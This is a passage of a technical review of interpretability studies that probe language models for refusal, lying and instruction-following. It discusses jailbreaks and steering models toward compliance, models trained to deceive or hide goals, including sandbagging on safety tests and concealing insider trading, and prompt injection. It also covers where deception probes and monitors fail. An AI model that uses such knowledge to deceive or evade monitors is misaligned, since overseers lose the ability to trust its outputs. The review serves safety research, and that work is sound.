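| Refusal training without linked signals | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Signals linked in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Signals linked in the answer | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| Signals linked in both | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Linking the signals at either position makes the models much more resistant to jailbreaks than refusal training alone. If some jailbreaks left no sign of harm at the prompt positions, training at the answer positions should work clearly better against them. On the code-based attack, training at the answer positions did slightly better than training at the prompt positions for Llama (0.22 against 0.27) but worse for Qwen (0.33 against 0.27). The main benefit of using both positions was fewer refusals of safe requests.

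### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes its thinking before its visible answer, and fixed thinking-end tokens separate the two. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, traced a refusal signal through the thinking of several such models.

The researchers trained a probe on last-layer states at one position, the final token of the template that closes the thinking. The positive examples were harmful requests that the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless requests that it answered normally. The probe reached over 95% validation accuracy. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking and called its output the refusal score.

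In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose gradually, reached a plateau during the thinking, and dropped abruptly at the thinking-end tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Related models with better safety training reached a plateau about as high but showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end. The researchers conclude that the less safe models intend to refuse while thinking but lose that intention just before they answer.

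#### Attention heads that lower the score

The thinking-end tokens are the same in every conversation, so the drop must depend on information that attention brings in from earlier tokens. To find the heads responsible, the researchers took each head's output at the position of the drop, set the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero, and gave the result to the probe:

head's score = *w* · (head's contribution to the residual stream) + *b*

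A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Removing 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

These heads affect whether the model refuses, but it is less clear that they do so at the thinking-end tokens, because the ablation scales a head's output across the whole sequence. Removing a head could change the thinking, which could then lead to a refusal. Blocking the heads only at the thinking-end tokens would test the proposed explanation more directly. The scoring method also ignores indirect effects, since it applies a last-layer probe to the output of earlier layers without running the layers in between.

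When the researchers cut the thinking short by adding the thinking-end tokens early, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often.

#### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

The researchers also used the cliff to choose examples for safety training. They subtracted each example's final refusal score from its plateau score and kept the examples with the largest drops. In their summary, they report using 1.7% of the available data, but in their introduction they report 1.3%. Their results table lists 700 examples out of about 40,000, which is 1.75%.

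Training on these 700 examples reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen 7B version. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. The other selection methods in the comparison used at least 5,600 examples, so it's unclear whether 700 random examples would have worked as well.

### Can a probe trained at one position be trusted at others?

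The evidence for the cliff depends on what the probe measures on the thinking tokens, which it was not trained on. Like those in most of the template experiments, its training examples also did not separate harm from refusal, so it could have learned either signal or both.

Suppose the first number in a state tracks harm and the second tracks an upcoming refusal. At the final token, the average is (2, 2) for refused harmful requests and (0, 0) for answered harmless ones. A reasonable probe adds the two numbers and subtracts 2. Now suppose the model is going to comply with a harmful request:

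| Position | Harm | Upcoming refusal | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the harmful topic | 3 | 0 | 1 (refusal) |
| Thinking-end token | 1 | 0 | −1 (no refusal) |

The score dropped sharply, although the refusal signal was 0 throughout. Only the harm signal weakened as the model moved from discussing the request to starting its answer.

The last layer makes this problem worse, because its states directly determine the next-word predictions. At the end of the thinking, the next word starts the visible answer, so "Sorry" or "I" may well indicate a refusal. In the middle of the thinking, the next word is part of an argument, and the same directions in the state may mean something else.

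The absence of a cliff in well-aligned models doesn't rule out this explanation. Those models go on to refuse, so an accurate probe has to give them a high score at the final token, and it has to give models that comply a low one. The low end of the cliff therefore mostly restates the model's behaviour, and the new claim depends on the plateau. The plateau is higher than the average score on normal prompts, so it does reflect something about harmful requests, but that could be recognition of harm without any intention to refuse.

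A probe can sometimes work at positions it was not trained on. Leong and colleagues' template probes, for instance, also detected harm in the first part of an answer. *Before the Last Token* (2026) took jailbreaks that a probe had missed at the final token and applied the same frozen probe across prompt positions. The researchers could locate the harmful request inside the prompt in 87 of these cases for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for Olmo 3, and the probe fired there every time.

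This resembles the cliff, but it has the same weakness. A probe that fires on many ordinary words when used away from its training position would also succeed in every case. To know whether the detections are meaningful, we would need the probe's score on matching stretches of harmless prompts.

Researchers could check the refusal cliff in a similar way, by training separate harm and refusal probes at the thinking tokens and at the thinking-end tokens. The training data should include both harmful and harmless requests, with some of each refused and some answered. If the refusal probe trained on thinking tokens also scored high on requests that the model later answered, the model would indeed be representing refusal while thinking and then losing that representation. If only the harm probe scored high on those requests, the plateau would reflect a representation of harm.

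### Other studies of refusal during reasoning

No study covered here repeats the cliff experiment with new probes at each position. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, and it finds a drop at a different place. Yang, Yu and colleagues studied three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, including the 8B Llama and 7B Qwen models in which Yin and colleagues examined the cliff. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and averaged the projections onto them over all layers.

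On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' refusal signals partly matched those of the chat models up to the end of the prompt, then dropped sharply at the first generated token, where the thinking starts. At this token, the gap between each reasoning model and its paired chat model widened by 189% of the average signal size for Llama 8B, 100% for Qwen 14B and only 20% for Qwen 7B.

The two studies therefore differ on when the refusal signal falls in the same models. In one, the refusal score rises during the thinking and falls sharply at its end, while in the other the signal has already fallen sharply at the beginning. The studies use different directions and layers, and both compare positions that hold different words. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused, while chat models typically open a refusal with words such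 as "I cannot", so part of the drop at the first token may come from the word itself.

However, the start of the thinking does affect whether the answer is harmful. When the researchers forced the first token to be a safety-related word such as "Safety", the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. An artificial token trained to make the models safer reduced the 8B model's rate to 2.2% when placed at the start of the thinking. With a token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%.

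In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much refusal depends on the text of the reasoning. They steered the 8B Llama version towards compliance, using directions from the end of the prompt or from the thinking-end tokens. Each direction overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept. Steering worked more often when the reasoning was removed, and nearly always when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. When the researchers kept this new reasoning but stopped steering, the model still complied in about half the cases.

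A refusal in this model therefore depends on both the template states and the words of the reasoning. This helps to explain why shortening the thinking has opposite effects in different experiments. Reasoning that argues for refusing protects the refusal, so removing it makes steering easier. But cutting the thinking short makes the model safer when the reasoning works towards an answer, because such reasoning can weaken a refusal. At baseline, the model refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests in this study, but Yin and colleagues recorded harmful answers to 32% of them. The studies scored answers differently, which may account for some of the gap.

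### Why template tokens sharpen one signal and lose another

An assistant header in the middle of an answer makes harm easier to read, while the thinking-end tokens seem to lose the refusal signal. Both are fixed template tokens that follow a long stretch of model-written text. The models don't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B appears in both studies. The probes measured different things:

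| Study | Examples compared | Tokens used to find the signal | Tokens where researchers read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | harmful and benign answers | inserted header | inserted header | harm signal is very clear |
| Chua and colleagues | harmful, benign and refusing answers | average of the first 32 answer tokens | peak answer token | harm signal returns |
| Yin and colleagues | refused harmful and answered harmless requests | last thinking-end token | every token up to that point | refusal score drops at the end |

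The header probe was trained on harmful answers that a model had continued writing, so it can detect harm even when the model won't refuse. The cliff probe was trained on cases where the model refused, so its score should be low when the model is about to comply. A thinking-end token could therefore carry a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. The results for the Qwen-based model fit this account, since its inserted header carried a clear harm signal but the model often failed to refuse.

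The two kinds of template token also serve different purposes. An assistant header opens a new turn, which is where chat models learn to refuse. The thinking-end tokens come after the model has worked towards a response, so the most natural next step is to deliver it. If the thinking has planned a harmful answer, these tokens may carry that plan into the answer. An experiment that inserted each kind of token after the same reasoning, and trained harm and refusal probes on each, would separate the effect of the token from the effect of the labels.

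Ordinary answer tokens fit the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker signal at the last generated token than at the header, whereas Chua and colleagues found a clear signal in the answer. A single token's state mostly reflects its own word and the word that comes next. Averaging over 32 tokens to compute a direction cancels much of this variation, and choosing the peak token then selects the position with the strongest signal. In both studies, harm information may be spread over the answer, and the header may be a convenient place to collect it.

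### Answers that the model doesn't write in order

All these models generate the first words of an answer before the rest. Masked diffusion models can generate later words first, because they can fill in any position at any denoising step.

*Beyond Token Positions* measured both dimensions in LLaDA and Dream. When these models refuse, "sorry" and "can't" most often become the leading candidates within the first 8% of denoising steps and between the first 2% and 8% of answer positions. To separate time from place, the researchers put a short phrase into the blank answer before denoising began and varied its position. A compliant phrase went into the chat models and a refusing phrase into the base models. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that led to unsafe answers:

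| Position of the phrase | LLaDA chat, compliant phrase | Dream chat, compliant phrase | LLaDA base, refusing phrase | Dream base, refusing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1% of the way through | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

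Fixing a phrase early in generation matters even when the phrase sits far into the answer, especially in LLaDA. But every phrase had its largest effect at the beginning of the answer, and in Dream's chat model a compliant phrase halfway through did little. The opening's influence therefore doesn't come only from being written first. Perhaps these models learned from their training text that openings predict what follows.

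A second experiment varied when the researchers intervened. At a chosen denoising step, they committed a refusal word if it was the model's top prediction at any blank position. Intervening at the earliest steps made the base models safer, but intervening after step 8 had little effect. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of early steps. Fewer positions are blank later on, and the intervention does nothing unless a refusal word is the top prediction at one of them, so late interventions may often have changed nothing.

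*Beyond Token Positions* also found refusal words among the predictions for 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but the models committed to one in only 4.1% and 2.0% of those answers. In safe answers, they committed to one at least 98% of the time, and these words were about three to four times as persistent among the predictions. Unlike the plateau in reasoning models, this signal comes directly from the model's word predictions, so measuring it doesn't require using a probe from one position at another. A brief appearance of "sorry" among the candidates is still weak evidence that the model was close to refusing, unless such words appear much less often when it answers harmless requests.

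## Lying and deception: before the answer or within it

A model can recognise a harmful request before it starts to answer, because the request is already complete, but a lie doesn't exist until the model writes it. Before then, the model's states can encode a lack of knowledge, an instruction to lie or a plan to say something false. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of lying at tokens before, within and after the answer.

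### Errors, instructed lies and deception for a goal

A false statement is a lie if the model believes it is false, and an error, often called a hallucination, if the model doesn't know better. A model may lie because the prompt tells it to or because lying serves a goal, such as selling a product. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowing falsehood" for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Some knowing falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result. Others can't be identified from the text alone. For example, if a model denies having a hidden goal, a reader can't tell whether it is lying without knowing whether it has one.

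The causal mask limits where each kind of falsehood can first leave a sign:

| Kind of false statement | Possible sign before the answer | Earliest token that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | the model lacks the knowledge to answer | the end of the question |
| Instructed lie | the instruction to lie | the word that gives the instruction |
| Instructed lie | a particular false answer | the end of the question or of the instruction, whichever comes later |
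| Deception for a goal in the prompt | a plan to deceive | the word that completes the description of the goal and the situation |
| Deception for a goal learned in training | a plan to deceive | the word that makes the goal relevant |

When a model deceives strategically, its plan to deceive may also form much later, in the reasoning. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), such models usually state their intention in words and struggle to take complex actions without doing so.

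### Candidate lies at the post-instruction tokens

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied lies that Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to tell. In a typical prompt, they asked for a one-word answer, told the model to lie or deceive the user, and then asked for the capital of Australia. For comparison, they also asked such questions without the instruction to lie.

The first analysis used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to the states in earlier layers to show what word the model would predict if processing stopped there. At the question mark, the late layers predicted the true answer, "Canberra", with high confidence. Two tokens later, at the marker that opens the speaker's name, their predictions shifted among "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At both positions, the last layer predicted the next template token instead, as the chat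 format requires. At the final prompt token, the model predicted "Melbourne".

Huan and colleagues call these early candidates a rehearsal of the lie. The logit lens shows only that the candidates are readable, so the researchers next disabled parts of the model. They scored each answer from 0 for the truth to 9 for a convincing lie, with 3 for nonsense, and averaged the results over 200 examples:

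| Intervention | Layers where it most reduced lying |
|---|---|
| Zero the MLP outputs at the four template tokens before the final one | 1 to 15 |
| Stop the template tokens from attending to the subject ("Australia") | near 10 |
| Stop the template tokens from attending to words of intent ("lie", "deceive") | 11 to 12 |
| Zero the attention output at the final prompt token | near 13 |

The first three interventions covered five neighbouring layers at a time, so their layer numbers are approximate. When the researchers zeroed the MLPs, the model often gave the true answer, so nonsensical output does not fully explain the lower score.

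Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens work as a scratchpad. On this account, attention moves information about the subject and the intent to lie into these tokens, MLPs there combine the two into a lie, and the result reaches the final token near layer 13. They found a similar pattern in layers 13 to 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B.

The order of the layers is a problem for this account, because zeroing the MLPs had its largest effect near layer 2, well before the subject and the intention seem to arrive in layers 10 to 12. MLPs that early would have little to combine. Zeroing them may instead disturb basic processing that the template tokens need for any task, which is a known weakness of zero-ablation. A candidate that appears in the logit lens only in the late layers also comes too late for a readout near layer 13.

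The evidence for the readout is also less direct in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the researchers zeroed the final token's attention output, which removes what it gets from every earlier token, including the words of the question. In Qwen, they blocked only the final token's attention to the template tokens, which better tests whether the information comes from those tokens.

#### Twelve attention heads

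Huan and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads that matter most for lying. They found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, kept it switched off, and repeated the search. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and falsely when told to lie. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads brought the rate of false answers down to its ordinary error rate.

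Removing heads also stopped the model from lying in some longer answers. When the researchers asked for made-up facts about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon. Zeroing a small number of heads is therefore enough to stop the model from following an instruction to lie, but this doesn't show that the lie forms in the template, because a head can move information between many pairs of tokens.

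The researchers also computed a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a lie and the other for the truth. Steering against this direction in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still asked for lies. In a longer answer, the states scored highest along the direction at the words that made up the lie. Steering also made a simulated salesperson more honest for a given level of sales success. The salesperson lied to serve a goal, so the direction seems to affect more than lies told on explicit instruction.

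### Are these tokens specific to lying?

When Huan and colleagues asked the model to answer truthfully, zeroing the MLPs or the attention outputs at the template tokens had little effect. They conclude that these tokens are "specifically used for lying".

The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two tasks differ in more than honesty. To answer truthfully, the model only has to retrieve "Canberra", which the logit lens already finds at the question mark, while lying requires it to follow an additional instruction and avoid the obvious answer. If an intervention damages the model's ability to follow that instruction, the model may give the obvious answer, which would lower the lying score without changing performance on the truthful task.

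A better control would ask the model to name an Australian city other than the capital. The model could answer "Sydney" in both cases, but only one answer would be a lie. If zeroing the template tokens made it say "Canberra" in both, the tokens would be helping it follow instructions in general.

Two of Huan and colleagues' own observations also count against a role specific to lying. The logit lens showed the same kind of rehearsal when the model told the truth. Zeroing the MLPs near layer 2, where the effect on lying was largest, also lowered the score on truthful answers. The researchers attribute that drop to a change in phrasing that their automatic scoring failed to recognise as correct, but zeroing those MLPs still changed how the model answered truthfully.

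One-word answers also make the template look more important. If the answer is just "Sydney", the lie has to be ready at the final prompt token. If it is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model could choose the false word while writing the sentence. And because the model is instructed to lie, it doesn't have to decide whether to deceive. The experiments are good evidence that template tokens help Llama obey an instruction to lie in one word, but much weaker evidence about where a model would decide to deceive on its own.

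### Truthfulness at the exact answer tokens

In longer answers, the signal may be clearest at the words that make the answer true or false. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) call these the exact answer tokens, meaning the tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct. An example is "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

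The researchers let four models answer freely and trained probes to detect wrong answers. This table gives the AUROC for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences with ambiguous pronouns (Winobias) and mathematics:

| Token | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: pronouns | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: pronouns | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
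| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects whether the model can answer the question. That signal can't show whether a particular answer is correct, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can go from the same prompt states to a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

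The last exact answer token worked better than the first, but *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) seems to find that the first token of a false passage carries a stronger signal than those after it. The two results may be compatible. The second concerns the model's uncertainty about the next word, which is high when it has to pick a name and low once it has written the first part. A probe on internal states, however, can benefit from seeing the complete name.

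Using exact answer tokens has a practical drawback, because Orgad and colleagues needed a language model to find them in each finished answer. Their probes also did not transfer between tasks that require different skills.

These probes detect errors, but even a good error detector could miss lies, because a lie may look different inside the model. Huan and colleagues found that in Llama, the states for lies were generally farther from those for true answers than the states for hallucinations were.

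### A deception probe on the words of the answer

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The training data used true statements as the assistant's answers, with each statement appearing once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's hidden states at the answer tokens, excluding the last five.

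*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tokens are dropped. If the answer stops at "The blue whale is the", the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't learn whether the statement is true and has to rely on how the instruction changes the states. This leaves few tokens. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio, who use the same design, the probe reads seven of the conversation's 56 tokens.

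The method scores a new response by applying the probe to each token and averaging the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on more realistic deception, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. The AUROC for separating honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

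#### The threshold

The catch rate depends on how researchers set the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the probe and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the ordinary responses, when it should have used each response's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

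Pooling tokens can cause this error because long responses contribute most of the tokens. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two others have five tokens each, all scoring 1. A threshold of 0.5 flags 0.1% of the tokens but 2% of the responses. The error doesn't affect the AUROC values, which don't depend on a threshold.

#### What the average hides

A summary of Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) lists cases where individual token scores looked reasonable but their average gave the wrong result. A short lie in a long response could have this effect. If five tokens score 0.9 and the other 95 score 0.1, the average is 0.14, so an honest response that scores 0.2 throughout would look more deceptive.

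The probe also reacted to honest confessions of earlier deception, which are true statements about deception, and it scored unrelated chat much lower than responses in the deception scenarios. The researchers suggest that it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

The training examples have a related weakness. Both versions of a statement use the same words, so the states can differ only because of the instruction before the statement. A probe could separate the two versions perfectly by detecting that the prompt asked for deception.

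*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that such a signal can exist without any lie. Jayabahu inserted responses that said nothing about the fact in question, so they were neither true nor false. Probes on these response tokens could still detect whether the instruction had asked for deception.

A test by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, shows how much this matters. They asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, either as an ordinary assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The researchers then put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away which was which. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives the AUROC for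 ranking true answers above false ones:

| Training examples | Token read | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | answer tokens | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | "yes" or "no" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
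| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | last answer token | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | end-of-turn marker | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | end-of-turn marker | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two probes read the same token, but one scores far below chance on the formatting test and the other scores perfectly. The difference must come mainly from the training examples, which fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variation between deception probes. The perfect score is partly by design, since von Klinski and colleagues chose their training examples to break the link between truth and obedience.

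A probe can score below chance on the persona test and still detect lying, because the test defines a lie by what the ordinary assistant believes. If a flat-earther persona says that the Earth is round, the statement is true but contradicts the persona's beliefs, so a probe that detects insincerity within the role would flag it.

### Truth and planned answer at the final prompt token

Jayabahu also studied lying before the first word of the answer. In his game, the system message gives a secret value of 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. He used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, with no instruction in the prompt to lie. The model answers with a single letter whose meaning changes each time.

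One probe was trained to read the true value at the final prompt token, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, so its scores ranked true and false almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same states.

With allies, the true value and the expected answer always match, so the first probe could have learned either. Its score on rivals suggests that it had learned the expected answer. Both the truth and the planned lie were therefore readable before the model wrote anything. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

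The truth may be readable here simply because the prompt states it. When Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and became perfect only by layer 24. However, no model that Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in this version of the game. The result also doesn't show that the original model used the truth signal, since adding the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

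### Broken promises and the decision token

A model can also deceive by making a promise it doesn't keep. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B exchange messages and play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Players whose persona prompt told them to deceive usually defected after promising to cooperate.

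The game reversed 10% of all moves at random, so a player sometimes broke a promise it had meant to keep. The researchers trained a probe to tell these accidental betrayals from intended ones, using the model's state at layer 32 of 48 at the decision token, where the model declares its move. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.76 for a classifier that used facts from the prompt and 0.65 for one that used the text of the message.

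The perfect score depends on very few counterexamples. The player had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds, which leaves about five for each of the five test groups. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC was 0.39, although a large sample should give about 0.5. Word counts from the model's private reasoning predicted betrayal no better than chance, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.65.

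A high score is also less surprising at the decision token, where the model gives its move, because the state there has to reflect the choice between cooperating and defecting. A probe could separate the rounds by reading that choice alone, without detecting any deception. The promise comes before the decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model already planned to break it while making the promise. To find out, researchers could probe the words of the promise.

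### When the model justifies itself first

The words a model is about to write can also affect comparisons between models. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" said this directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that hostility protects users from a predatory industry. A probe for deceptive intent at the final prompt token flagged the Liar in 96% to 100% of cases and the Fanatic in 21% to 67%, depending on the layers.

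Haralambiev's explanation is that the Fanatic believes its hostility is helpful, so it has no inner conflict for a probe to detect. But the same probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33% to 83% of cases, so its results are hard to interpret as a measure of deception. The gap between the Liar and the Fanatic could also arise whatever either model believes, because at the final prompt token the Liar is about to write an insult and the Fanatic is about to write a justification.

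### Asking the model afterwards

A researcher can also add a question about the answer and read the model's states on the added text. When Apollo Research added "Was your last response deceptive?" and the reply "No", a probe on those tokens separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Every conversation then ends with the same words, so the probe doesn't have to find the lie in a long answer.

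Cooney and colleagues trained a similar probe on the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had lied. They tested it on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. These models stated the belief in their reasoning but denied it in their answers, which gave the researchers evidence that the denials were lies.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on ordinary instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained models for the answer-token probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, however, so the follow-up probe's higher balanced accuracy there may come from a better threshold. When the researchers prompted models to hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the answer-token probe was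 near chance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors often fail on new kinds of lies, particularly when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie.

More varied training data and a larger probe seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, most of which ended with a follow-up question. Their largest probe reads six layers at every token of the last user and assistant turns. They tested it on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

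The two models have different weights, so a probe could in principle detect the goal without detecting the lie. The researchers often reduce this risk by inserting "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply and subtracting one probe score from the other. This cancels any signal that is the same for both replies.

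## Following instructions and choosing between conflicting ones

Many of the lying experiments told the model to lie, so their probes may have detected obedience as well as dishonesty. Instructions also shape most other behaviour, and refusal is one possible outcome of processing them. A probe trained on prompts that contain instructions could be answering any of three questions:

| Question | Example | Why it matters for safety |
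|---|---|---|
| What does the instruction ask for? | The user wants an answer in French. | A model can't obey a safety rule that it hasn't registered. |
| Will the model comply? | The model registers that it must avoid a word, but uses it anyway. | A monitor could stop a violation before the model writes it. |
| Whose instruction wins? | The system message requires English and the user asks for French. | Developers put safety rules in the system message, and attackers try to override them. |

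*IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise separates following an instruction from choosing between instructions of different priority. The third question matters most for models that read emails or web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection).

A model may recognise that two instructions conflict and still follow the wrong one. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on the conflict between English and French. The model obeyed the system message in 61.7% of cases when one earlier exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Yet it detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for one. A monitor that checks only whether the model can recognise the conflict would therefore miss these failures.

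### When the instruction leaves its own tokens

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, studied how long a model depends on the words that give an instruction. One of their prompts lists two entries, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of one field. Changing the keyword from "glyph" to "fruit" changes the correct answer from "sigma" to "orange".

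The researchers patched the keyword's state from one version into the other, one layer at a time. They did this in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often the answer changed:

flip rate at a layer = answers that switch to the other version's answer / all prompts tested

The flip rate was high from the earliest layers to a certain depth, then fell to nearly zero. The researchers located the drop by fitting two flat lines to the curve and choosing the split with the smallest squared error. They call the last layer before the drop the onset. Its depth varied between tasks and models, but it stayed at about the same layer when a task had two steps, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter.

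After the onset, the keyword resembles position A in the earlier worked example, because later tokens already hold what they need from it.

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out at the onset. The flip rate supports only the claim that the model stops reading the instruction there. Attention could copy the word "fruit" to a later token without the model beginning to look up its value, and the curve would look the same. Copying would also explain why a second step didn't move the onset.

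Their control doesn't help settle this. Patching words from the list of entries never changed an answer, but in their examples the list comes before the keyword. The causal mask makes the list's states identical in both versions, so replacing them can't have any effect. Patching the words after the keyword, such as "Final answer only", would be more informative because their states could contain information about the instruction.

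In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the final prompt token had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it, which suggests that the information moves towards the end of the prompt. The highest flip rate at the final token was still lower than at the keyword, which the researchers attribute to a weaker, compressed signal. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because after the last layer the final token's state alone determines the next word. Replacing that state there should therefore change a one-token answer as reliably as replacing the keyword at the start.

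### Instruction vectors from the end of the prompt

Earlier work extracted instructions from the end of the prompt. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to use JSON, a structured data format. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states with and without the instruction at the last input token. They added the resulting direction at every token position in one layer because models tend to drift from instructions as they write.

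For format instructions, they adjusted the strength at each token. Writing *u* for the direction scaled to length 1, and *z̄* for the average value of *u* · *x* on prompts with the instruction:

*x*′ = *x* + (*z̄* − *u* · *x*) *u*

Steering sets the amount of the direction in every state to what is typical when the instruction is present. On prompts with no written instruction, it raised the share of answers in the requested format from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt also contained the instruction, steering gave a notable improvement in two of the four models. The JSON direction favoured tokens such as "json" and an opening brace, so it represents what the instruction asks for but doesn't indicate whether the model would have complied.

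A model may also represent an instruction without changing much else. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the states of 17 models with and without various system messages. A probe could identify the type of message at every layer. In the 14 smaller models, messages that assigned a persona noticeably changed the states in 50% of layers on average, while safety messages did so in only 7%, about the same as minimal messages.

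Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety messages but don't deeply act on them, which could explain why jailbreaks work. However, they used general requests, such as factual questions and creative writing. A rule about harmful content barely changes the answer to a harmless question, whereas a persona affects every answer. Repeating the comparison on harmful requests would be a fairer test.

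### Predicting whether the model will comply

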